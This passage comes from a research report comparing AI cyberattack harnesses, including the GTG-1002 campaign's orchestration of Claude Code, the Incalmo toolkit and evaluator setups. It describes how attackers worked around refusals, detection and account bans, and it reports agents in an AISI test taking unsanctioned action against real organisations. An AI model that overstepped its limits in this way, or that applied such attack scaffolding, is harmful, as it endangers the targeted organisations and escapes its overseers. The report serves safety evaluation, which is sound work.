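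The same test exposed a weakness in planning. Sonnet 4 once tried to save a script in a folder that didn't exist. It worked out the problem and created the folder, but then dropped its plan and tried something else without writing the script. Irregular concluded that long-term planning remained a challenge "without extensive scaffolding". A few months later, GTG-1002 built some of that scaffolding by keeping the state of each attack in files outside the model.

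Irregular has since built a more realistic test, described in *CyScenarioBench*, that simulates companies with working websites, monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and employees who vary in how easily they can be fooled. At the lowest of its three levels, the model performs a single task, such as writing a piece of code. At the middle level it follows one path through an attack, and at the highest it runs a whole campaign with several possible paths. Irregular builds the scenarios from real incidents and keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. It has also extended its scoring system to cover whole operations, as *Introducing SOLVE+* explains.

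This is much closer to what GTG-1002 did than a CTF is. But Irregular says the benchmark does not yet comprehensively cover several model instances coordinating their actions, which was the central feature of GTG-1002's design.

Developers choose different tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's list, Anthropic has cited Cybench and CyberGym, while OpenAI has cited CVE-Bench. Both have also cited SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary software engineering. Readers who compare the companies' published cyber results are therefore often comparing different tasks, as well as different harnesses and numbers of attempts.

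### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

In mid-2025 UK AISI found that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and did not transfer well from one model or task to another. Its response was a checklist for its own research teams, who study cyber misuse among other risks. The checklist has three aims, namely sound experiments, shared results and good craftsmanship in building prompts and scaffolds. AISI does not present it as a strict sequence, but for a team that wants to improve a cyber harness, the items fall into roughly this order:

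1. Set a baseline. The team measures the model in a plain set-up first, because a gain means little unless there is something to compare it with.
2. Decide what kind of analysis the experiment is for. Testing whether one particular tool helps requires a different design from finding the highest score the team can reach.
3. Run a pilot study, which can reveal broken tasks or a faulty harness before the team spends most of its budget.
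4. Keep the tasks for improving the harness apart from the tasks for the final score. The checklist warns against data leakage, which occurs when information about the final tasks influences the choices that the team makes along the way.
5. Look for egregious failures, such as commands that never return, and fix them.
6. Check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, including asking for step-by-step reasoning.
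7. Record the results in a common format, including the changes that did not help, so that another team doesn't repeat them.

In the fourth step, evaluators separate the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together bodies from nine countries and the European Union, calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), citing AISI's protocol, suggests a three-way split. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five tasks, tune the harness on about 70 to 80 percent of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent for a final test.

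For cyber tests, this leaves very few tasks for the final score. Cybench's 40 tasks might be split into four for exploration, 27 for tuning and nine for the final test, so each final task would count for 11 percentage points of the score. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Wei and colleagues kept a larger share for the final test, using 54 of the 90 usable InterCode tasks for development and 36 for testing.

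The split keeps evaluators from overestimating performance, because a harness tuned to particular tasks will score higher on them than on new ones. Attackers have less reason to care about this. An attacker who can build a copy of the victim's system can tune the harness to that copy, and it doesn't matter if the harness then works nowhere else.

NAAIMES formally excludes tests of agents from its scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. For scaffold design, it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's guidance and a METR protocol.

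### Who gets which version of the model

Evaluators sometimes have much better access to a model than attackers do. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to find its maximum ability, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards help. They often test a third time as close to release as possible, in case later training has changed the model.

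Outside evaluators can get similar access. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), AISI used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Classifiers are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's output.

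Without this kind of access, a low score could mean either that the model was unable to do the task or that it refused. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and why, along with any attempts to get around them. It also recommends reading the transcripts for subtle refusals, which an average score would hide, and acknowledges that there is no robust way to prevent unintended refusals.

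GTG-1002 had to work against all of these protections. The group first had to get Claude to cooperate, then keep its activity from being noticed. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them. An evaluator can let an agent run until it has used 100 million tokens, but for an attacker on a commercial service, every extra hour increases the chance of losing the account.

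An attacker can avoid refusals and bans by running an open-weight model on private machines, but that model will probably be weaker than the best closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Evaluators and attackers who use the same open model start from the same weights, so their setups differ only in harness and budget.

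Evaluators work under restrictions that attackers don't have. NAAIMES advises them to disable internet access where a test doesn't need it, partly because models look up benchmark answers online. Evaluators also have to keep their agents contained. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since tightened the security of its tests.

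### The harnesses side by side

The table compares GTG-1002's framework with two test harnesses. Wei and colleagues' version of the NYU CTF agent represents typical benchmark harnesses, and AISI's harness for testing Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models represents those of well-resourced evaluators. "Not reported" means that the published account does not give the detail.

| Part | GTG-1002's framework | Typical benchmark harness | AISI's harness, 2026 |
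|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, version not reported | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model | Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models from several developers |
| Central program | Claude Code inside a custom orchestration layer | Purpose-written loop | Not reported |
| Tools | Commodity tools, a browser and remote command lines, through MCP servers | Command line and standard security software | Network access; other tools not reported |
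| Memory | Text files kept between sessions, with a separate context for each target | Record of the current attempt only | Not reported |
| Division of labour | Many sub-agents in parallel | One model instance | Not reported |
| Limit per attempt | Not reported | 20 rounds by default | 2.5 to 100 million tokens |
| Attempts | Not reported | 12 by default | 5 or 10 |
| Checking | Callbacks from the target and human review | Automatic check of the flag | Flags for CTFs, steps completed for ranges |
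| People | Chose targets and approved each escalation | None during a run | Set the objective; any role during a run not reported |
| Target | Roughly 30 real organisations | Puzzles that reset after each attempt | Puzzles and simulated networks without active defenders |
| Safeguards | Refusals, detection and account bans | No provider monitoring, because the researchers ran the model themselves | Not reported for these tests |

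## Ready-made coding agents compared with purpose-written loops

The attackers of 2025 built on Claude Code, a ready-made coding agent, while most benchmark teams wrote their own loop. If Claude Code performs much better than those loops with the same model, the attackers had an advantage before they added anything. The comparisons published so far suggest that it performs much better than a weak loop but only slightly better than a good one.

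### What a commercial coding agent adds

A commercial agent runs the same basic loop as a benchmark harness, with far more software around it. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) wrote a minimal security agent in 1,344 lines of code. The harnesses they compared it with, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have between 293,000 and 600,000 lines.

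Much of that extra code handles work that a plain loop leaves to the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Claude Code takes a task through fixed phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and restricts the tools each sub-agent can use. Claude Code also arranges the context so the provider can reuse computation from earlier turns, which makes long sessions cheaper. Codex used to let the model organise the work and relied on the operating system to contain it, but OpenAI has since added a planning mode and defined roles for sub-agents.

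Managing context and recovering from errors can improve an agent's performance a lot. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a harness and ran each version twice on 100 software tasks with each of three models. The first version had no context compression and no retries. The second compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The third also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

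| Model | Minimal harness | With compression and retries | With checks and recovery added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The full harness added between 8.5 and 13 percentage points. Researchers wrote all three versions, so the experiment shows what these parts can contribute and that a benchmark team can build them without buying a product.

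Tuning is harder for outsiders to copy. A company that trains a model can adapt its agent to how the model behaves, and METR describes Claude Code and Codex as explicitly optimised for their makers' models. The interface used to call the model also affects performance. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 percent on one software benchmark from using its own newer interface instead of the generic one that many evaluators use.

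### Results on software benchmarks

In a typical task on SWE-bench Verified or the newer SWE-bench Pro, the agent gets a code repository and a description of a problem, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes.

On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in SEAL, the benchmark's standard harness, and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL. Zhang and colleagues took these figures from a leaderboard published by a vendor, Morph. They point out that public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so the gain can't be attributed to any one feature of Claude Code.

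Epoch AI found similar effects on SWE-bench Verified, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These gaps aren't evidence that the best harness was a commercial product.

A more complex harness does not necessarily perform better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, compares published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 76.8 percent in mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of Python, and 77.6 percent in the much more complex OpenHands. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent using a harness it has not published. The survey attributes Anthropic's higher score to choices such as prompts, computing power and picking the best of several candidate answers.

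The gap between the two public harnesses is too small to mean much. With a lower reasoning setting, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent, so the setting mattered more than the choice of harness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems during training. Memorised answers help in any harness, so contamination could make the harnesses look more alike than they are.

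Commercial agents did not even come out consistently ahead on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Guo and colleagues compared leaderboard entries that used the same model:

- Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 percent in Claude Code, its lowest result, and 76.4 percent in the best harness, Meta-Harness.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4 percent in Google's own Gemini CLI, also its lowest, and 80.2 percent in TongAgents.
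- GPT-5 scored 49.6 percent in Codex, its highest result, and 33.9 percent in mini-SWE-agent.

Teams competing on a leaderboard have a reason to tune their harnesses to its tasks, and they may also use more tokens. Meta-Harness gave Opus 4.6 a median of 755,000 input tokens per trial, compared with 79,400 in Terminus 2, a plain research harness that scored 62.9 percent. The rankings may therefore reflect tuning and token use on this benchmark as much as the general quality of the products.

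Purpose-written loops also vary widely in performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a small version of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, a research harness for software repair, and 34 percent in a general-purpose harness. How good a ready-made agent looks can therefore depend on which loop it is compared with.

### METR's comparison with its own harnesses

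METR compared ready-made coding agents with the loops it had already developed and used for its published results. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need.

In February 2026, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* reported results for two models that METR had already tested on its tasks in other harnesses. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, having earlier used ReAct, a plain loop that takes one action at a time. It ran GPT-5 in Codex, having earlier used Triframe, a more elaborate harness in which one instance of the model advises on strategy, several propose actions and others rate them. Triframe executes only the highest-rated action.

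Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the harness METR compared it with. METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results to see how often the ranking changed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own harness, in only 14.5 percent, so the evidence leans slightly towards Triframe.

METR also checked whether its setup had put the products at a disadvantage. It read transcripts of tasks where they did much worse, and re-scored some correct answers that its software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. In case Claude Code needed more tokens, it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary result barely changed. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might work better in Codex, though it doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon.

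The transcripts show some drawbacks of using a product built for software developers. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more work. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once realised at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it could query a function only a limited number of times, and in several runs it used most of those queries in a script that never printed the results.

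These findings are compatible with the 9.5-point gain on SWE-bench Pro, even though both involve Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. SEAL may be a weaker baseline than METR's version of ReAct, and Claude Code was designed for work like repairing repositories. METR's result also doesn't rule out a moderate improvement. METR thought its integrations with the two products were still rough, and that better prompts to keep the agents from giving up early might help.

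METR's explanation for the result is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes, while METR's agents had no human input. Attackers used Claude Code more as its designers intended, with a person who could step in, so it may help them more than it helped METR's agents, though METR did not test this.

*ResearchGym* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on AI research tasks. Overall performance and bottlenecks were similar with its own harness, Claude Code and Codex. It used a different model in each product, however, so its results separate the effect of the harness from that of the model less cleanly than METR's do.

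### The same comparison on security tasks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran five harnesses with the same model on 33 Cybench tasks. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15. Mistral Vibe, a simpler commercial coding agent, solved 10. The researchers' own 1,344-line agent, GCAI, also solved 10, and CAI, an existing security framework, solved seven.

The budgets were unequal. CAI had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per run, and Claude Code read more than six times as many tokens. But Codex read only slightly more than GCAI (339 million against 294 million) and still solved five more tasks, so token use doesn't explain the whole gap. Tuning a harness to its maker's own models probably doesn't either, because the model used, alias2-mini, was not one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. With only 33 tasks, some of the gap could be due to chance, and GCAI solved two tasks that Claude Code, Codex and CAI all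 failed. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in one of the harnesses, but that would not lead them to favour Claude Code or Codex.

More specialised harnesses can outperform ready-made coding agents. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested unmodified coding agents on XBOW, a set of 104 web-hacking tasks, and compared them with published results for purpose-built penetration-testing systems. Codex with GPT-5 solved an average of 67.3 percent per pass, against 76.9 percent for MAPTA, which has separate roles for coordinating, executing and validating an attack. With GPT-5.2, Codex solved 79.8 percent, against 85.0 percent for PentestGPT V2.

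With two attempts per task (pass@2), Codex overtook both systems, at 77.9 and 88.5 percent. Two passes with GPT-5 cost about $55, compared with about $21 for MAPTA's single pass. The comparison is indirect because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the specialised systems and had to repair about 40 of the tasks before using them.

The same study found large differences between ready-made agents. With GPT-5 and the same spending limit, Codex solved 70 tasks in each of its two passes, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi 58 and 46. OpenCode and Pi are open-source coding agents that work with models from several companies. They stopped earlier on many failed attempts, which made them cheaper but left them fewer chances to recover. Adding detailed security instructions to Codex didn't help, and unmodified Codex did better than both variants tested. Replacing GPT-5 with the newer GPT-5.5 raised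 Codex's average to 92.3 percent, a much larger gain than any harness had produced with GPT-5.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compared Claude Code and OpenCode on 70 closely matched tasks that required exploiting operating system flaws. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions, tools and call limit. Claude Code solved 31 tasks and OpenCode solved 20, a gap that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.035). The advantage came from the Linux tasks, as Claude Code solved five of the 20 Windows tasks and OpenCode solved six.

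### How far the software results carry over

A security task resembles a software task when the agent mainly has to read code, write a script, run it and fix what went wrong. Dhakal and colleagues argue that many web attacks work this way, which helps explain why a general coding agent solved most of their benchmark. But how much a particular harness helps can vary sharply between kinds of security work.

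Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, published by a security company, shows this most clearly. Wiz ran the same models in several coding agents, with three attempts per task. These are its results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in source code | 176 | 49.4% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| Testing live programming interfaces | 19 | 84.2% | 78.9% | 36.8% |
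| Web hacking puzzles | 31 | 41.9% | 41.9% | 38.7% |
| Exploiting cloud misconfigurations | 20 | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Overall, including a fifth category | 257 | 47.6% | 36.8% | 26.2% |

Claude Code far outperforms OpenCode at finding flaws in source code, the category closest to a developer's everyday work, but has no lead in the web puzzles. Gains measured on software repair may therefore be a good guide to an agent's ability in vulnerability research but a poor guide to its ability to break into a web application.

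Wiz's data also support the idea that companies tune their agents to their own models. Wiz ran ten models both in their maker's agent and in others, and all but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest in their maker's agent. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Code came within three points of Gemini CLI on three of Google's models, while OpenCode was far behind both.

None of these security comparisons used a cyber range, which would be closer to GTG-1002's operation. METR's results on longer tasks give some reason to doubt that a commercial agent would do much better on a range than a good purpose-written loop, but those tasks involved other kinds of work.

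### Evaluators who now run coding agents

Some evaluators tried ready-made coding agents before the attacks became public. METR first tried Claude Code in April 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and later with Claude Opus 4. It also tested Codex for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It saw no major improvement over its own harnesses in any of these tests.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, added both products to its tests in February 2026. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs them through Inspect-SWE, a package that connects ready-made coding agents to the Inspect framework. METR used the same package. AISI already runs its tests on Inspect, so it could probably add the products fairly easily too.

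Epoch AI still uses a simple loop by default, with file-editing tools modelled on Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Scores improved significantly when it upgraded the loop, test environments and token limits in February. It recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and a leading product such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current systems can do. Safety testers usually need the second kind of measurement.

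RAND, a policy research organisation, used Claude Code to revisit an earlier study in which people with AI assistance had mostly failed the harder CTF tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened minimally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding. RAND did not run the same models in a plain loop, so it is unclear how much Claude Code contributed to the result.

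## Security tools and the way the model calls them

GTG-1002 used a coding agent, which gives the model a command line, and connected MCP servers to it. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic published a toolkit that lets the model name a goal, such as getting into a particular machine, while ordinary software works out the commands. On simulated networks with dozens of machines, the same model usually succeeded with this toolkit and almost always failed with only a command line. Newer models have narrowed the gap because they can do more with a command line alone.

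### Three kinds of tool interface

Suppose an agent has to find the web servers on an unfamiliar network and get into one that has a known flaw.

With a bare shell (a command line and nothing else), the model itself decides which program to run, writes the command, reads the raw output and, if it finds a flaw, writes the code to exploit it. A mistake at any point can end the attack. But the shell is the most flexible interface, because the model can run anything installed on the machine and write any tools that are missing.

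The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification defines a tool as a function with a name, a description and a list of the settings it accepts. The harness gets a list of tools from an MCP server and passes their descriptions to the model, which picks one and fills in the settings. The server checks the input, runs the program behind the tool and returns the result. If the program fails, the error can go back to the model, which may be able to correct its call. The model no longer has to write commands in each program's own syntax, but it still has to choose the right program, interpret the result and decide what to do next.

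The MCP specification doesn't limit how much one tool call can do. A tool might read a single file or run an entire attack, so a harness that uses MCP may leave nearly all the work to the model or nearly none. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol doesn't enforce this, and attackers can leave it out.

With a goal-level toolkit, the model specifies an outcome, and code written by specialists chooses the technique, runs it and reports whether it worked. The model needs much less technical knowledge, but the toolkit can only do what somebody has programmed it to do.

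| | Bare shell | Commodity tools behind MCP servers | Goal-level toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Complete commands and scripts | The name of a tool and its settings | A goal and a target |
| Who chooses the technique | The model | Usually the model | The toolkit's code |
| What comes back | Raw output | Output, sometimes in a fixed format | A short result, such as a newly captured machine |
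| Unforeseen situations | The model can write something new | Depends on the tools offered | Fails unless someone has written code for it |
| Example | Anthropic's January 2026 test | GTG-1002 | Incalmo |

### How Incalmo separates planning from execution

Incalmo (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) is based on the way expert human attackers plan in stages and rely on dependable tools for each stage. It therefore lets the model request five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search it for information, and take data out. The model writes its plan as short Python functions, which can combine several tasks. For example, one function might look up every network visible from outside and then scan each of them.

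Programs called task agents carry out these requests. Despite the name, the standard ones contain no language model. When the model asks to get into a machine, for example, the task agent looks up which known flaws might give access, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it.

Three other programs support the model and the task agents. One keeps a structured record of the network, which the model can query. Another searches that record for possible attack paths. The third maintains the connections to captured machines, so later commands reach them reliably.

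One of the test networks is a replica of the one at the credit agency Equifax, where attackers stole data in 2017. It has 50 machines, including 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4 began by requesting a scan, which found web servers with a known flaw. It asked Incalmo to break into one, but that server gave no way further into the network. The model then had Incalmo break into the other and search it, which turned up login details for the databases. Incalmo worked out how to move the stolen data through the web server to the attacker's machine, and the model repeated the process for every database. The attack took 54 minutes. Sonnet 4 made the strategic decisions, including the one to abandon the first server, and never had to write an exploit.

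### Results on 40 networks

Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand and generated the other 30 with a program. Depending on the network, the agent has to steal important data or gain full control of important machines. An agent succeeds on a network if it reaches at least one of these assets in at least one of five runs, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

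The researchers first ran several existing systems on ten of the networks to find the strongest competitor. These included the security framework CAI and PentestGPT, which suggests commands for a person to enter. A conventional attack program with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model also failed. The best system gave Sonnet 4 a plain shell and instructions written with help from an expert at a leading AI company. The researchers could not include GPT-5 or OpenAI's earlier reasoning models because OpenAI's safeguards stopped them from carrying out attacks.

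Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and on three with the shell. With Incalmo, it succeeded in all five runs on 28 networks and in at least one run on nine others, which makes at least 149 successful runs out of 200. With the shell, it did not succeed in all five runs on any network, so it had at most 12 successful runs.

Capturing all the critical assets was harder, and Incalmo did so in only nine networks. It captured at least half of them in 21 networks. Both counts combine the assets it reached across the five runs. The model sometimes stopped after the first asset, although it could have queried Incalmo for more attack paths. The shell agent captured at most 24% of the critical assets in any network.

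The three networks on which Incalmo failed all required scans from outside the network and again from inside it. The model apparently didn't account for the two scans giving different results, so it could fail at planning even when well equipped.

### Why the shell agents failed

Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each of the ten networks in their first comparison and checked the agents' logs against it. They studied the plain shell agent most closely, on the two networks where it had done best. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no flaw. Other systems had similar problems. PentestGPT often suggested covering its tracks on the attacker's own machine, and CAI found the external web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and gave up.

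When the shell agent chose a relevant task, it carried out the task incorrectly 6% to 41% of the time. In one run, Sonnet 4 picked the right flaw but wrote an exploit that didn't work. An error like this sets the agent back especially far in a network attack, because it can't discover anything behind the machine it failed to enter.

The agent also handled captured machines badly. It often sent each new command through the exploit it had used to get in, or relied on remote logins that an ordinary firewall would block, instead of setting up a stable connection. This worked well enough on a network where one machine led directly to the next, but it failed on other networks and became less reliable with each additional machine in the chain. Long command outputs also filled the agent's context, which probably made it harder to keep to a plan.

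The counts of irrelevant commands are only as accurate as the reference solutions. The researchers looked for valid alternative routes by hand but may have missed some. Any they missed would make the shell agent look somewhat less purposeful than it was, but wouldn't affect its success rate.

### Which parts of the toolkit mattered

Singer and colleagues then changed parts of Incalmo and tested the modified versions on the same ten networks, or on three of them when the tests were expensive.

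| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Each of ten models succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks |
| Model cannot query the network record or the attack paths | Success in one to five fewer networks |
| 19 small, fixed operations in place of the five goals | No success with any model in any network |
| Language models in place of all the standard task agents | No success in three networks |
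| Language model in place of one standard task agent | Success in all three networks for some tasks, including moving between machines |

The version with 19 small operations is the closest to a set of MCP tools. Each operation did one thing, such as reading a file or using one particular exploit, and Incalmo's own code uses the same operations. The models could also still query the network record and the attack paths, but they couldn't combine the operations into an attack. This doesn't prove that MCP tools would fail in the same way, because the models could not run any other commands, whereas many MCP set-ups, including GTG-1002's, also let the model use a command line.

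The tests with language models as task agents used Claude Sonnet 3.5 for both planning and execution, and limited each agent to ten interactions per task. Sonnet 3.5 showed promise at every task except searching a captured machine for information, but its attacks never succeeded when it had to do all the tasks, probably because the individual agents' failures compounded. At least with this model, splitting the work into clear tasks wasn't enough, and Incalmo also needed code that performed them dependably.

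That code made the choice of model less important. Smaller models with Incalmo succeeded in nine of the ten networks, while larger ones with a shell succeeded in two. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's small model at the time, attacked successfully, though less efficiently. In one run it broke into all 15 external web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes. An evaluator who tests only the strongest model with a shell could underestimate what a small model can do with better tools.

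### How far the lab result carries over

The gap of 37 to three overstates how much a similar toolkit would help an attacker on a real network. Anthropic notes that some of Incalmo's tools were built with the test scenarios in mind, and that Incalmo would need new ones to threaten real networks. The same researchers designed the toolkit and the test networks, which had no active defenders, and the attacks used only known flaws. An agent whose toolkit already contains the right exploit has a large advantage over one that must write its own.

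The shell agent might also have done better with more time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that performance kept rising with the computing power used per attempt. Incalmo needed far less computing power. Sonnet 4 read an average of about 269,000 tokens per attack, and the most expensive experiment, with Sonnet 3.5, cost about $15. A toolkit can replace some of the computing power that a model would otherwise use to find the right commands.

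Even so, models released before the 2025 campaigns could plan an attack across many machines if something else handled the technical details. Anthropic's website lists its first account of Incalmo under June 2025, about three months before the company detected GTG-1002. In that account, models fully compromised five of ten test networks and partly compromised four more. Researchers had therefore already got models to carry out multi-machine attacks like GTG-1002's in the lab, although the lab networks were easier targets.

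### What a newer model did with only a shell

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" with only a shell and standard open-source tools (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*). Earlier models had needed the custom toolkit.

On a companion page, Anthropic compares three set-ups on the Equifax replica. Sonnet 3.5 with a shell explored the attacker's own machine, concluded the environment was too restricted and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model took the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 with a shell found the web server in about two minutes, identified the software, recalled its known flaw, wrote a working exploit and reached the databases.

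Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 could reason strategically when the toolkit handled the technical work, but lacked the knowledge and problem-solving ability to do that work itself. Sonnet 4.5 apparently had enough of both for this network. Sonnet 4, which came between them, used a shell to steal data from one database server on the network.

The newer model was still unreliable. It succeeded in two of five runs on the Equifax replica, and without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks that Anthropic tested. It is also slightly unclear how much data the model stole. According to the statement that Schneier quotes, it stole all the simulated personal data, but the companion page lists "2+ database files" for its example run. Both accounts can be true if another run went further or if the example shows only part of the theft.

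Sonnet 4.5 also reached the databases by passing its commands through the original exploit, the method Singer and colleagues had called brittle. On this network it mostly avoided the older agents' irrelevant and badly executed tasks, but it hadn't adopted a more reliable way to control captured machines, which may be one reason it failed in three of its five runs.

The toolkit's advantage therefore shrank as the models learned to do what its code had done for them. RAND argues that unskilled attackers, who used to need code from better programmers to exploit even known flaws, can now have Claude Code write and run it on demand. The Equifax flaw is an easy case, though, because it has been public since 2017 and is well documented. A toolkit may keep its advantage longer with obscure or recent flaws, which a model is less likely to remember.

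This makes toolkits useful to evaluators as an early warning. Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo could steal the data from the Equifax replica before any tested model could do so with a shell. If that pattern holds on other networks, testing today's model with a strong toolkit gives some idea of what a later one will do with ordinary tools. But one network is weak evidence, and the five on which Sonnet 4.5 made no progress show that the delay can be longer. Claude Mythos Preview's later success on a cyber range doesn't show whether a plain shell is now enough, because AISI doesn't report which tools the model had.

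### Where GTG-1002's tools fit

GTG-1002's MCP servers were closer to a shell than to Incalmo. They mostly connected Claude to remote command lines, a browser and ordinary security programs. According to Anthropic, Claude researched the flaws and wrote the exploits itself, whereas in Incalmo the toolkit's code does this work.

Some of the servers offered more than a shell. The connections to testing frameworks may have let Claude start a long series of checks with one call, and the callbacks confirmed that its exploits had worked. Anthropic doesn't describe the individual tools, so a few of them may have bundled as much work as Incalmo's tasks.

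The orchestration layer above the servers looks much more like Incalmo. It kept a similar record of the attack and assigned nearly the same tasks, but to Claude sub-agents rather than specialised code. The closest lab equivalent is the version of Incalmo in which language models did everything, and that version failed in all three networks.

GTG-1002 had advantages over the lab version. Its model may have been stronger than Sonnet 3.5, its agents could work for hours instead of stopping after ten interactions, and people checked the results before the riskier steps. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly treats the campaign as evidence that models are tactically useful with the right scaffolding and human help, but not yet robust enough for a fully autonomous campaign.

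A shell-like interface also suited GTG-1002's targets, which were organisations with different systems. Writing dependable code for each would have been slow, so it made sense to let the model improvise and have people check its work. Incalmo, by contrast, was tested on networks whose flaws were known in advance, so code could be prepared for them. An evaluator who wants to test the kind of attack GTG-1002 carried out should therefore start with a coding agent, a shell and standard tools. Adding Incalmo would show how much further the model could go with better tools than GTG-1002 is known to have had.

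## Memory, divided tasks and parallel agents

GTG-1002's framework kept text files on every target and split each attack among sub-agents. Both choices help when the record of a long attack grows too large for the model to use well. Only a few studies measure how much memory and sub-agents add. Memory probably helps an agent finish longer chains of steps, and parallel sub-agents have mostly helped it search more widely. The main evidence that many agents can also get further against a single target comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026.

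### Why long attacks strain the context

A basic agent loop adds every command's output to the context. In one run by Singer and colleagues on a simulated company network, a shell agent using Claude Sonnet 4 executed 108 commands and finished with a context of 54,000 tokens, or about 158,000 characters. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths, roughly a fifth of the total.

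Sonnet 4 can read far more than 54,000 tokens, so the agent had not filled its context window. It probably struggled because the plan and a few useful facts were scattered among pages of output that no longer mattered. Singer and colleagues did not test the same agent with a less cluttered context, so they can't say how many of its failures the clutter caused.

Network attacks are especially prone to this problem because a fact can become useful long after the agent finds it. For example, a password found on one machine may matter only when the agent reaches another machine many steps later. Weak agents fail too early for this to matter. PentestGPT can compress its context, but it never needed to because it executed at most six commands on these networks before giving up.

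### Four remedies, and who had them

The simplest remedy is for the agent to write what it has learned to files, which the agent or the harness reads back later. These notes survive a restart, and a person can read them. However, the model has to judge what is worth writing down, and a false claim in the notes can mislead later sessions. GTG-2002's instruction file was also persistent context, but it held the operator's methods and priorities rather than the agent's discoveries. Anthropic does not say whether the agent used its logs as memory.

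A state store moves record-keeping into ordinary software. In Incalmo, programs read the output of each command and update a record of the network. The raw output stays out of the model's context, and the model doesn't have to decide what to record, but someone has to write code to parse each tool's output.

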